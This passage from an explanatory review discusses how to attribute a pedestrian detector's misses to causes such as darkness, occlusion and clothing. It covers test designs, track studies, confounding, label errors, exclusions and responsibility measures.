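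The gain from retraining is weak evidence about what caused the misses, because adding any one group improved the results for all the others. Adding Cybertrucks improved detection of Diamondback bicycles more than adding any amount of ordinary data did. A team that saw fewer missed bicycles after adding Cybertrucks would therefore have little reason to conclude that Cybertrucks had caused the misses.

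Each simulated street also contained 20 pedestrians, but the published scores cover only vehicles. The same procedure would work for pedestrians if the analyst scored the chosen person instead of the whole image.

### One change at a time or every combination?

Resnick and colleagues also made two edits in a row. Changing a vehicle into a Kawasaki motorcycle was harmful in 6.5% of cases, and changing the weather to dark and cloudy was harmful in 19.4%. Changing the weather and then the vehicle was harmful in 62.5%. The two edits may interact strongly, but the researchers couldn't explain such high figures, and they found signs that scenes no longer resembled ordinary traffic after two edits.

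To measure an interaction, the analyst needs all four combinations of two attributes. If m₀₀ is the miss rate with neither change, m₁₀ and m₀₁ the rates with one change each, and m₁₁ the rate with both, then

interaction = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀

The choice of design decides whether these rates are available.

| Design | Renderings per scene, five attributes with two values each | What it can estimate |
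|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 6 | The effect of each attribute from one starting point |
| Full factorial | 32 | Average effects and all interactions |
| Randomised | Any number | Average effects and the interactions included in a regression |

Changing one attribute at a time takes little compute and is easy to explain. But if every change starts from a clear day with nobody hidden, the results don't show how darkness affects the detection of a pedestrian who is already half hidden.

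A factorial design renders every combination of attribute values and uses more of the images to estimate each effect. With 800 images and three two-valued attributes, one-at-a-time testing has four conditions of 200 images, so each effect compares 200 images with 200 others. The factorial design has eight conditions of 100 images, so each effect compares 400 images with the other 400. Each effect is an average over the other two attributes, which may hide large differences if the interactions are strong.

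A full factorial design is impractical for long lists of attributes, because ten attributes with four values each already have more than a million combinations. In a randomised design, the analyst draws the value of every attribute independently for each rendering and analyses the results with regression. Attributes such as darkness and distance are then uncorrelated, apart from chance. Physical links remain, so distance still determines a pedestrian's height in pixels.

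Random draws can also produce scenes that would never occur. Resnick and colleagues found that random edits were harmful in 13.2% of cases, compared with 10.2% for edits chosen by the language model. They suspect the extra failures came from unlikely scenes. An analyst can exclude impossible combinations, but doing so brings back some of the correlation.

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents software for combining changes in this way and gives an example of a failure that one-at-a-time testing could miss. An image classifier was generally very accurate on an orange at twofold zoom but failed at that zoom in one brightly lit mountain scene. Testing different zooms on a single background would have found this only if the analyst happened to choose that background.

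### Reflective clothing on a test track

Some of the clearest evidence of interactions comes from real cars. In a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards a crossing adult dummy. Using dipped headlights, they tested every combination of two crossing directions, three levels of street lighting and four outfits: black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, and white.

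The table, from the institute's summary *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much two of the cars slowed on average before reaching the dummy.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
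| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one.

Suppose the researchers had started with black clothes on an unlit road and changed one thing at a time. For the Honda, white clothes alone would have made no difference to the speed reduction, and 10 lux of lighting alone would have added 9 percentage points. Together, they added 95. For the Mazda, the jacket alone added 23 points and 20 lux of lighting alone added 54. Adding both gains to the starting speed reduction would predict 107%, but the actual figure was 62%. The jacket made the Mazda slow down more on dark roads and less on the best-lit one.

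The exact percentages are uncertain. The study had 167 runs for 78 combinations of car and condition, or about two each, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests. They usually stopped testing a condition after two very good or two very bad runs in a row. A car with a 50% chance of braking fully and a 50% chance of not braking at all would get the same result in its first two runs half of the time, so it could easily look consistent. The Honda's difference between 95% and 62% with the pedestrian in white clothes may therefore be due to chance.

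The result for the strips is more reliable. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy when it wore them, under any lighting or in either crossing direction, in probably about a dozen runs per car. The Mazda slowed for plain black clothes at every light level, so adding the strips made it stop reacting. Kidd and Spivey don't know why, but they suggest the strips may have broken up the human outline. The strips changed both the dummy's brightness and its visible shape, and separating those effects would take more outfits, such as one with strips that don't mark the joints.

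The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports a similar test with four other cars. It compared ordinary clothes with a full high-visibility outfit by day and at night, with five runs for each combination. By day, a Honda Accord avoided the dummy in all ten runs. At night, it avoided the dummy in two of five runs with ordinary clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes. A Chevrolet Malibu did better at night with high-visibility clothes, avoiding the dummy in three runs, compared with one in ordinary clothes. These runs are too few to show much by themselves. Even if clothing made no difference to the Accord at night, both of its successes would fall among the runs with ordinary clothes 22% of the time.

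A test track can't hold everything fixed as a renderer can. AAA accepted runs in which the car's speed was within 1.6 km/h of the target and its sideways position within 0.3 m. Within those limits, the Accord's five night runs with ordinary clothes ranged from no reaction to a complete stop. For each lighting condition, AAA finished the runs with ordinary clothes before starting those with high-visibility clothes, so anything that changed during the evening, such as fading twilight, could look like an effect of clothing. Testing the outfits in random order would prevent this.

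A collision on the track also doesn't prove that the detector missed the dummy. By day, a Tesla Model 3 warned of the dummy in ordinary clothes in all five runs, so it had clearly detected something, but it never braked automatically and hit the dummy twice. To study missed detections, the analyst needs the detector's own output, which carmakers rarely release.

### Do generated edits change only one attribute?

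Building a simulated city takes a lot of work, and its people may look artificial. Generative image models can produce or alter realistic pictures from a short instruction, but when told to change one attribute, they may change others too.

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) chained several models together to get more control in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*. Each stage set one property of a car, such as its colour, angle or size, and the last stage generated a background around it. A detector labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 versions of the background. When the researchers made the car larger, the detector was right in 13 of 16. Turning another car by 10° changed the detector's label from "suitcase" in all 16 versions to "car" in all 16.

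These comparisons don't fully isolate one attribute. The last stage paints the background to fit the car, so enlarging the car probably also changed the beach somewhat, even with the same seed. The standard model for this step also tended to extend the car beyond its outline, which would have changed its size and shape. Boreiko and colleagues retrained the model to reduce this problem and ran other tests on plain backgrounds, where it doesn't arise. Their method handles only one object at a time, so it can't yet test occlusion.

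Later and larger models still make unwanted changes. For *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev and colleagues used Google's Imagen 3 to edit aerial pictures, with instructions to preserve everything except the attribute being edited. In one example, changing the weather from cloudy to sunny also changed the positions and colours of the cars. In others, the model left some vehicles in place when told to remove them all, or made no visible change. The edits were meant to even out the mix of attributes, and they did for season and scene type, but the imbalance in weather almost doubled.

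*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a model that scores each edit on whether the object keeps its shape, position and category, whether the attribute reaches the requested value, and whether anything else has changed. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), a system for editing driving scenes, can change a pedestrian's clothing or replace the pedestrian altogether. For a causal comparison, changing the clothing is far better than replacing the pedestrian, because a replacement can differ in age and clothing at once.

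Even a good check can overlook differences that matter to a detector, such as a slight change in texture or noise. The analyst can test for this with a null edit, which passes the picture through the editing model with an instruction to change nothing. Suppose that, among 1,000 pedestrians, an edit from day to night makes the detector miss 60 it had found and find 10 it had missed, while the null edit makes it miss 30 and find 10. The miss rate rises by 5 percentage points with the night edit and by 2 with the null edit. If the effects of editing and darkness add up, darkness accounts for 3 of the 5 points.

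Neural rendering may eventually combine the strengths of both approaches. It reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from recorded pictures, so that an analyst can move real objects and re-render it. Resnick and colleagues saw it as a way to apply their method to real streets. Panev and colleagues, however, point out that these reconstructions mix shape, lighting and texture, which makes it hard to change one aspect of a person's appearance without changing others.

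### From rendered images to real ones

An effect of 5 points in simulation means that this detector missed 5 more pedestrians per hundred when the analyst darkened these rendered scenes. The effect may be the same on the road, but that depends on whether the detector responds to real darkness as it does to rendered darkness.

Leclerc and colleagues tested how well a classifier's results on renderings predict its results on real photographs. They used a room and a set of objects for which they had 3D models, and picked ten renderings of each object, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated these scenes in the real room and photographed them from the same angles. The classifier's result on the photograph matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

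Even with 85% agreement, a 5-point effect measured in simulation could be wrong. Suppose the 85% held for pedestrians, and equally for those the detector found and those it missed in the rendered images. A rendered miss rate r would then correspond to a real miss rate of 0.85r + 0.15(1 − r). The rendered rates of 20% by day and 25% at night become 29% and 32.5%, so the effect shrinks to 3.5 points. If the renderer also makes nights too dark, agreement will be worse at night than by day, and the real effect could be close to zero.

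The better check is therefore to photograph the same dummy in the same places under both conditions and compare the real effect with the rendered one. If the same share of outcomes changes as in the rendered example, 200 real pairs would give an interval of about ±3.6 points around the effect, which is enough to confirm the direction of a 5-point effect but not its size.

Retraining on real data is a less direct check. Panev and colleagues found that city scenes were a weak point for all nine combinations of detector and training set. When they added real pictures of the weak scene types to the training data, average precision rose by as much as 13 points. But they measured the gain on generated pictures, so it doesn't show how much the detectors improved on real ones. They had also compared different groups of pictures instead of pairs, and a generated city differs from a generated desert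 in much more than the type of scene.

Rendered results probably need checking most when the attribute involves unusual materials. In Leclerc and colleagues' experiment, agreement tended to be lower for metal objects, such as a hammer and a drill, than for a bowl or a mug, perhaps because the software didn't reproduce their reflections well enough. Reflective strips send headlight beams back towards the car, and a simulator that renders them as bright paint could easily miss the failure that IIHS found on its track.

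## How do unrecorded, mislabelled or excluded cases mislead the analysis?

Unlike a simulator, a driving dataset contains only what people or software have recorded. An attribute may be missing from the table, a label may be wrong, or a pedestrian may be missing altogether. Any of these faults can create an apparent effect or hide a real one.

### How strong would an unrecorded cause have to be?

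In the stratification example, the miss rate was 2.9 percentage points higher at night than by day once both groups had the same mix of distances. Suppose that dark clothing, which nobody recorded, raises the miss rate by 10 points at any hour and distance. If 69% of the night pedestrians and 40% of the daytime ones wear it, whether near or far, clothing alone produces a gap of 10 × (0.69 − 0.40) = 2.9 points. Darkness would then have no effect at all. For a linear model, the general rule is

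bias = (effect of the unrecorded cause on misses) × (difference in that cause between the groups)

Statisticians call this Cochran's formula and economists call it the omitted-variable bias formula, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022). The bias can make an estimate too high or too low. If night pedestrians wore lighter-coloured clothes than daytime ones, 2.9 points would understate the harm of darkness.

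Nobody can calculate this bias without data on clothing. But a sensitivity analysis can show how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain the whole result. A common measure is the E-value, which starts from the ratio RR between two miss rates:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A confounder could explain the whole association between an attribute and the misses if it is associated with both by a factor equal to the E-value, but not if both of its associations are weaker than that. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives an E-value of 1.92 for a ratio of 1.3 and 3.41 for a ratio of 2.

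The detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The ratio is 1.84 and the E-value is 3.1. A confounder can be weaker on one side if it is stronger on the other. Heavy occlusion is a candidate, since the detector in the KITTI study missed largely occluded people nine times as often as visible ones. The bound behind the E-value is

largest possible bias = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

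where a and b are the two associations. With b = 9, the bound reaches 1.84 when a is about 2.1, so heavy occlusion might explain the whole gap if it were about twice as common among children.

That is the worst case, and it requires nearly every child to be heavily occluded. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a yes-or-no confounder that uses the actual share of each group affected. If 20% of children and 10% of adults were heavily occluded, the bias would be (1 + 0.2 × 8) / (1 + 0.1 × 8) = 1.44, and children would still be missed about 1.28 times as often as adults. If 29% of children were heavily occluded instead of 20%, occlusion would explain the whole gap. Part of any such difference in occlusion would also be a mediator, as in the matching study.

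For linear regression, Inoue and colleagues describe a similar measure, the robustness value, which is about 3.4% for the 2.9-point gap. A confounder could erase the gap if, after accounting for distance, it explained about 3.4% of the remaining variation in both lighting and misses.

Neither measure shows whether such a confounder exists. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that using them usually requires judging directly how large a bias is plausible. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people misuse the E-value, but cite a survey in which 52 of 69 comparison papers did not discuss unmeasured confounding.

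### Misses that the recorded attributes cannot explain

Another approach is to look for pedestrians who should have been easy to find. In *Validation of Pedestrian Detectors by Classification of Visual Detection Impairing Factors*, Hagn and Grau (2022) rendered street scenes with about 150 different human figures and ran a detector trained on similar rendered scenes. They described each pedestrian by ten numbers: the position, height and width of the bounding box, the distance, the number of visible pixels, the occluded share of the body, and three measures of contrast with the background. They then trained a small neural network to predict from these numbers whether the detector would find each pedestrian. The network's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall, was 0.93 out of 1.

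Hagn and Grau next tested two detectors trained on photographs, one from CityPersons and one from EuroCity Persons. When the small network classed someone as detectable but the detector missed them, the ten numbers did not explain the miss. Hagn and Grau attribute such misses to gaps in the training photographs, all of which come from Europe. They listed the figures missed this way in more than 10% of their appearances, 23 for the CityPersons detector and 15 for the EuroCity Persons detector. Both lists include a man in traditional Arab clothing and several people who are sitting or kneeling, some of them children.

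One woman on both lists, who had a luggage trolley, was counted as missed for a different reason. The annotated box included the trolley, but the CityPersons detector drew its box around the woman alone, and the two boxes overlapped too little to count as a match. More photographs of women with trolleys would help only if their annotated boxes also included the trolley.

The other figures are also only suspected causes. The ten numbers leave out blur and background clutter, for example, which could make a person hard to find. "Detectable" also meant detectable by a network trained on rendered people. A detector trained on photographs might miss the man in Arab clothing because few people in its training set dressed like him, or because the rendered cloth looked unrealistic. Retraining it with added photographs of people in similar clothes and testing it again would help separate these explanations.

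### Can the image stand in for missing attributes?

An image still shows clothing, pose and background when nobody recorded them. An analyst could have a neural network summarise each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjust for that. This can work when the attribute under study is not itself in the image. *Integrating Earth Observation Data into Causal Inference* (2023) considers the effects of programmes whose locations depend on objects that an image shows. Adjusting for the image is enough if it contains all the information about the confounder, but some confounding can remain if it shows those objects imperfectly.

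Darkness, however, is visible in the picture, so the embedding encodes it too. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) call this problem visual treatment leakage in *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data*. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) had described a similar problem with documents. Liu and colleagues used double machine learning to study how an influencer's skin tone affects the number of likes on Instagram. This method predicts both the attribute and the outcome from the control variables, then estimates the effect from what those predictions leave unexplained. If the controls encode skin tone, they predict it too well and leave little variation to compare. The prediction of likes can also absorb part of the effect of skin tone.

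Liu and colleagues measured the harm from leakage by adding it to embeddings of real Instagram pictures and generating outcomes with known effects between −0.3 and +0.3 standard deviations. The average root mean squared error was 0.317 with adjustment for the embedding and 0.168 without, which shows that adjusting for an embedding can be worse than not adjusting. The researchers chose how much leakage to add, so the harm could be larger or smaller in other datasets.

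To fix this, they made a second version of each picture with the skin lightened or darkened, and trained a network to ignore whatever differed within the pair. The error fell to 0.052. On 232,089 real posts, the estimated effect of darker skin changed from −1,455 likes with the ordinary embedding to −522 with the new one (95% interval −1,070 to +26). They recommend checking how well the embedding predicts the outcome on new data. The ordinary embedding's predictions were slightly worse than guessing the average number of likes every time, which they treat as a sign of leakage. Poor prediction can have other causes, though, especially for an outcome as variable as likes.

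An attribute can affect a camera-based pedestrian detector only through the image, so adjusting for a complete description of the image would make the estimated effect of darkness zero for any such detector. Adjusting for an image embedding, which is a less complete description, removes an unknown part of the effect.

*Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) uses medical scans as evidence of a hidden confounder, such as how ill a patient was. The scans were taken before treatment, so the treatment can't have altered them, whereas darkness has already affected a picture of a pedestrian at night.

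### When the labels are wrong

Software can fill in missing attributes, but it makes mistakes. The 2025 study by Gannamaneni and colleagues, in which the model CLIP labelled pedestrians, works out how those mistakes change the miss rate of a slice. Let p be the precision of the label "child", meaning the share of people labelled as children who really are children, and let q be the precision of the label "adult". If the detector's misses don't depend on whether the label is right, the observed miss rates are mixtures of the true ones:

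observed rate for "child" = p × (true child rate) + (1 − p) × (true adult rate)

observed rate for "adult" = (1 − q) × (true child rate) + q × (true adult rate)

Solving the two equations gives

true child rate = [q × (observed "child" rate) − (1 − p) × (observed "adult" rate)] / (p + q − 1)

Suppose 80% of the people labelled as children are children (p = 0.8), 90% of those labelled as adults are adults (q = 0.9), and the detector misses 30% of the first group and 12% of the second. The true miss rate for children is (0.9 × 30% − 0.2 × 12%) / 0.7, or about 35%. For adults it is about 9%. The wrong labels reduce the gap from almost 26 percentage points to 18, because the observed gap is always p + q − 1 times the true one.

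The researchers estimated the precisions by checking 60 labelled examples per attribute by hand. The table gives their results for age, along with the share of the true gap that would remain visible.

| Dataset | Precision of "young" | Precision of "adult" | Share of the gap still visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 0.69 | 0.95 | 64% |
| Cityscapes | 0.56 | 0.99 | 55% |
| RailSem19 (railway scenes) | 0.42 | 0.97 | 39% |

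When the precisions of the two labels, p and q, add up to nearly 1, the labels contain almost no information and the correction becomes unstable. For blur in BDD100K, the precisions were 0.71 for "blurry" and 0.48 for "not blurry", so p + q − 1 is only 0.19. With 60 checks per label, the 95% interval for p + q − 1 runs from about 0.02 to 0.36, so the correction could multiply the observed gap by anything from 3 to more than 40. The algorithm discards slices when p + q − 1 is too close to zero.

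Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on celebrity portraits that had separate attribute labels to compare with CLIP's. By those labels, an image classifier failed to recognise a person in 69% of the pictures of women in hats. With CLIP's labels the rate appeared to be 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. In the other six slices they list, the corrected rate was 4 to 18 percentage points too high. They argue that overestimating a weakness is safer than underestimating it, which is reasonable when looking for problems, but comparing the sizes of two effects requires more accuracy.

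### When the labeller and the detector fail together

The correction assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss a child whether or not the label is right. The researchers found that this isn't always true, and poor light or occlusion can easily cause both a missed detection and a wrong label. Epidemiologists call a labelling error "differential" when its frequency depends on the outcome, as *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* explains.

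Take 200 children and 400 adults, with the same precisions as before.

| | People | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Children labelled "child" | 160 | 40 (25%) |
| Children labelled "adult" | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Adults labelled "adult" | 360 | 18 (5%) |
| Adults labelled "child" | 40 | 8 (20%) |

The detector misses 70 of the 200 children, or 35%. But it misses only 48 of the 200 people labelled as children, or 24%. It also misses 48 of the 400 people labelled as adults, or 12%. The formula gives 27% from these figures, which is still well below the true rate because many of the missed children are labelled as adults.

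The full equation in the paper has extra terms for this dependence. To fill them in, someone has to check by hand how often the detector misses people who are labelled correctly and how often it misses people who are labelled incorrectly. The researchers left the terms out because they considered this too much work, particularly for combinations of attributes.

### A badly measured confounder

Errors in an attribute that the analyst only adjusts for also mislead the analysis, because they leave some of the confounding in place. In the first invented example, darkness had no effect and distance explained the whole 15-point gap between day and night. If the near and far labels are wrong for one person in five, at random, the miss rate among people labelled near is 11.8% by day and 21.1% at night. Among those labelled far, the rates are 25.0% and 37.1%. Standardising then gives a gap of 10.6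 points, so the adjustment removes less than a third of the confounding. Even if only one label in twenty is wrong, a gap of 3.6 points remains.

Each labelled group still mixes near and far people, and a larger share of them are far away at night. An analyst who saw the gap fall from 15 to 10.6 points might conclude that distance explains a little of the gap and darkness explains the rest.

Adjusting for a poorly measured confounder usually removes some of the confounding. In simulations with yes-or-no variables and random errors, *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (2020) found that the adjusted estimate was between the raw difference and the true effect in 94% of runs. Because this failed in the other 6%, the adjusted estimate is not a guaranteed limit on the true effect. If the analyst can measure distance accurately for a random sample of pedestrians,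 for example with LiDAR, they can use that sample to estimate how much confounding remains after adjusting with the less accurate labels.

### Pedestrians who are left out

The last fault, exclusion, affects which pedestrians are in the table. Suppose there are 1,000 pedestrians by day and 1,000 at night, and the two groups differ only in lighting. Some of the missed pedestrians have a badly placed box that slightly overlaps them, and others have no overlapping box.

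| | Found | Badly placed box | No overlapping box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, within 50 m | 720 | 40 | 40 |
| Day, beyond 50 m | 120 | 20 | 60 |
| Night, within 50 m | 700 | 20 | 80 |
| Night, beyond 50 m | 40 | 10 | 150 |

Darkness raises the miss rate from 16% to 26%. Three common exclusions change this result. For the last, suppose annotators overlooked 140 of the distant night pedestrians for whom the detector gave no overlapping box.

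| Who is included | Missed by day | Missed at night | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16.0% | 26.0% | +10.0 points |
| People with an overlapping box | 6.7% | 3.9% | −2.8 points |
| People within 50 m | 10.0% | 12.5% | +2.5 points |
| People whom annotators noticed | 16.0% | 14.0% | −2.0 points |

In the second row, darkness appears to help because it turns badly placed boxes into complete misses, which then drop out of the analysis. The matching study excluded such misses by removing everyone with an IoU of zero. The resulting error depends on how many people are left out and how they differ from the rest. It was small in the KITTI test of the occlusion score.

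Darkness doesn't change how far away people are, so excluding pedestrians beyond 50 m still gives the correct effect, 2.5 points, for those within 50 m. That figure is misleading only if someone applies it to all pedestrians. There can be good reasons for such a limit, and Feifel and colleagues argue that an evaluation should concentrate on people close to the vehicle. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians who filled few pixels, partly because neither CLIP nor a human could label them reliably, and partly because size would have dominated the search for weak slices. Their findings about clothing and skin colour therefore apply only to people who appear fairly large in the image.

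Unannotated people are the hardest to deal with, because nothing in the dataset shows that they exist. In *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, Hagn (2024) compared two rendered datasets with Cityscapes, the real street scenes on which CityPersons is based. The rendered datasets had many more pedestrians at around 50 m. Hagn attributes this to human annotators struggling to draw boxes around people who appear so small, while a renderer records everyone. The rendered scenes may also contain more people at that distance than real streets do, so the difference doesn't show how many people the annotators overlooked.

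Annotators can find some of these people by marking them in later frames, when the car is closer, and tracing them back to the earlier ones. An analyst who can't do this can still calculate how many overlooked people would change the conclusion. In the last row of the table, the detector missed 120 of the 860 annotated night pedestrians. If it also missed k people without annotations, the night miss rate would equal the daytime rate when (120 + k) / (860 + k) = 0.16, which gives k = 21. So if the annotators and the detector both missed more than about 21 people at night and none by day, the miss rate would be higher at night than by day, instead of lower.

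## Can a miss be assigned to one attribute at all?

A miss can sometimes be assigned to one attribute. If a detector misses a pedestrian at night but finds the same person in the same place by day, darkness caused the miss. But many missed pedestrians are small, dim and partly hidden at once, and for some of them, changing only one of these attributes would not have led to a detection.

Asking for "the cause" also mixes two questions. One is how much an attribute changes the miss rate over many pedestrians, which an average causal effect measures. The other is why the detector missed a particular person. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses "general causality" for claims about many cases, which help with prediction, and "actual causality" for claims about one past event. An attribute with a large average effect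 may have played no part in a given miss.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

An attribute is a necessary cause of a miss if the detector would have found the person had only that attribute been absent, with everything else unchanged. It is a sufficient cause if it produces a miss by itself in an otherwise easy scene. Suppose the detector missed three pedestrians, all in the dark and partly hidden by a van, and an analyst renders each in four versions.

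| | Light, visible | Dark, visible | Light, occluded | Dark, occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian A | Found | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Pedestrian B | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| Pedestrian C | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |

For A, darkness is both necessary and sufficient, and the van is irrelevant. For B, darkness and occlusion are both necessary, but neither is sufficient on its own. For C, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Only lighting the street or only moving the van would not have helped C, but doing both would have.

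C's miss is overdetermined, meaning it has more causes than were needed to produce it. Elimelech and colleagues illustrate this with two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest. If one match is enough to start the fire, removing either arsonist alone would not prevent it, so a test that removes one at a time finds no cause. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) reports the same problem in traffic. When two road users accelerate from opposite sides towards a third who is standing still, the paper's measure assigns each of them zero responsibility for trapping the third.

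Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by allowing other changes before testing a cause. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing that cause would change the outcome. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For pedestrian C, the light matters only once the van is moved, so darkness has a responsibility of 1/2, as does occlusion. For pedestrian B, both have a responsibility of 1. The degrees add up to 1 for C and 2 for B, so they are not shares of the blame.

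Four renderings can still leave the cause unclear. In another example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, but only Suzy's throw caused it to break. Something similar can happen inside a detector. Suppose a person stands behind someone else at night, and non-maximum suppression removes their box because it overlaps the box of the person in front. Without the person in front, the box would have survived suppression, but darkness would have kept its confidence below the threshold. The four outcomes are the same as for pedestrian C, but here crowding caused the miss, and darkness would have caused it if crowding hadn't. To see this, the analyst needs the detector's boxes from before non-maximum suppression.

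### Explaining crashes of simulated cars

Researchers have recently applied these definitions to self-driving cars, though not yet to missed pedestrians. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, studied simulated cars that a neural network steered around obstacles. They define two kinds of explanation for a crash:

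- A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the same crash when all the others are gone. No obstacle can be left out of the set.
- A necessary explanation is a smallest set of obstacles whose removal prevents that crash.

A sufficient explanation helps an engineer reproduce a failure, and a necessary one helps to avoid it. In one example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash, and so do obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, although those two alone could not have caused it. Likewise, darkness and occlusion are each a sufficient explanation for the miss of pedestrian C, and the pair is the necessary one.

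Crashes with a single cause seem to have been uncommon in these simulations. In Elimelech and colleagues' earlier study of 32 crashes, the smallest sufficient explanation contained a median of two obstacles on tracks with six obstacles, and three on tracks with 12 or 15. One of them would normally be the obstacle the car hit.

Testing every set of obstacles takes many simulations, so Yaacov and colleagues first estimated each obstacle's responsibility from 50 random changes. They then removed obstacles in order of estimated responsibility until the outcome changed, and put back any that hadn't needed removing. They always kept the obstacle the car hit, since removing it would prevent the crash without explaining much. Across 15 track designs and 1,500 crashes, this method took 5% to 78% fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search, depending on the track and the number of obstacles.

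They also looked for a similar scene without the crash by moving only the obstacles in the necessary explanations. In the simpler of two simulators, this always worked, but so did moving obstacles at random. In the more realistic one, it worked more often than random changes or DeCaF, an existing method. Where all three methods succeeded, the new method's scenes were the closest to the original in 74 of 75 settings. Its main advantage in the simpler simulator was therefore that it changed the scene less.

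Applying this to missed pedestrians raises a difficulty that Elimelech and colleagues discuss for the shape of the track. An obstacle can be absent, but a track must have some shape, so they kept the shape fixed and explained each crash given that track. Every scene also has some light level, so an analyst asking whether darkness caused a miss has to specify which light level to compare it with. If the detector misses someone in the dark and would also miss them under a street lamp, but would find them at noon, then darkness is a necessary cause compared with noon but not compared with a lamp-lit night.

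The simulated cars also always did the same thing in the same scene, but sensor noise can change a detector's result. The analyst therefore has to render each version several times and report how often the detector misses the person.

Many attributes also vary by degree. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an attribute's responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change involving that attribute that prevents the failure. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the older definition. The new definition gave them values from 0.36 to 0.90, with the three highest going to the obstacles that formed the sufficient explanation.

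For pedestrians, this definition requires a common scale for attributes measured in different units, and the images can't be used to determine which scale is right. Suppose the detector would have found someone with either two more stops of light or 5 m less distance. If one stop counts as much as 10 m, d is 2 for light and 0.5 for distance, so distance has the higher responsibility (0.67 against 0.33). If one stop counts as much as 1 m, d for distance rises to 5, and light has the higher responsibility (0.33 against 0.17).

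### From single misses to miss rates

Suppose an analyst has rendered 100 missed pedestrians, all of them dark and occluded, in the same four versions.

| What would have made the detector find them | Pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Either more light or no occlusion | 30 |
| Only more light | 20 |
| Only no occlusion | 10 |
| Only both together | 25 |
| Neither, nor both together | 15 |

With more light, the detector would find 50 of the 100 missed pedestrians, and with the occlusion removed it would find 40. Thirty pedestrians count towards both figures because either change alone would be enough. Another 25 count towards neither because their misses are overdetermined, and the detector would find them only with both changes. With both changes it would find 85 in total, so the misses can't be divided into 50% caused by darkness, 40% by occlusion and 10% by something else.

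An analyst can't recover this table from average effects alone. Suppose they know only the three totals, 50, 40 and 85, and that every pedestrian detected after one change is also detected after both. The number of overdetermined misses could then be anything from 0 to 35. Even a perfect regression or causal graph would provide only these totals, since both estimate miss rates for groups. Identifying which misses are overdetermined requires several versions of the same scene.

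An evaluation can avoid double counting by putting every miss into exactly one category, but it then needs a rule for which attribute takes priority. The scheme by Feifel and colleagues checks occlusion first and divides only the people classed as clearly visible into foreground and background, based on their height in pixels. A missed person who is both small and heavily occluded therefore counts under occlusion, even if the detector would have missed them because of their size alone. This order doesn't interfere with the scheme's purpose, which is to measure misses close to the car separately, but checking height first would give a different breakdown of the same misses.

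### Lost events and added noise

Feng and Zhou, in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, measured a strong interaction between lost events and added noise, both of which can accompany darkness. They tested the event detector EvRT-DETR on three damaged versions of six of the brighter recordings. They deleted 70% of the events at random in one version, added random noise events (about 10% as many as there were real ones) in another, and did both in the third.

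| | No added noise | Light noise |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 42.7 | 38.4 |
| 30% of events | 29.9 | 13.9 |

Losing events alone lowered average precision across all six object classes by 12.8 percentage points, and noise alone lowered it by 4.3, a sum of 17.1. Together they lowered it by 28.8 points, so 11.7 points of the loss appeared only when both were present.

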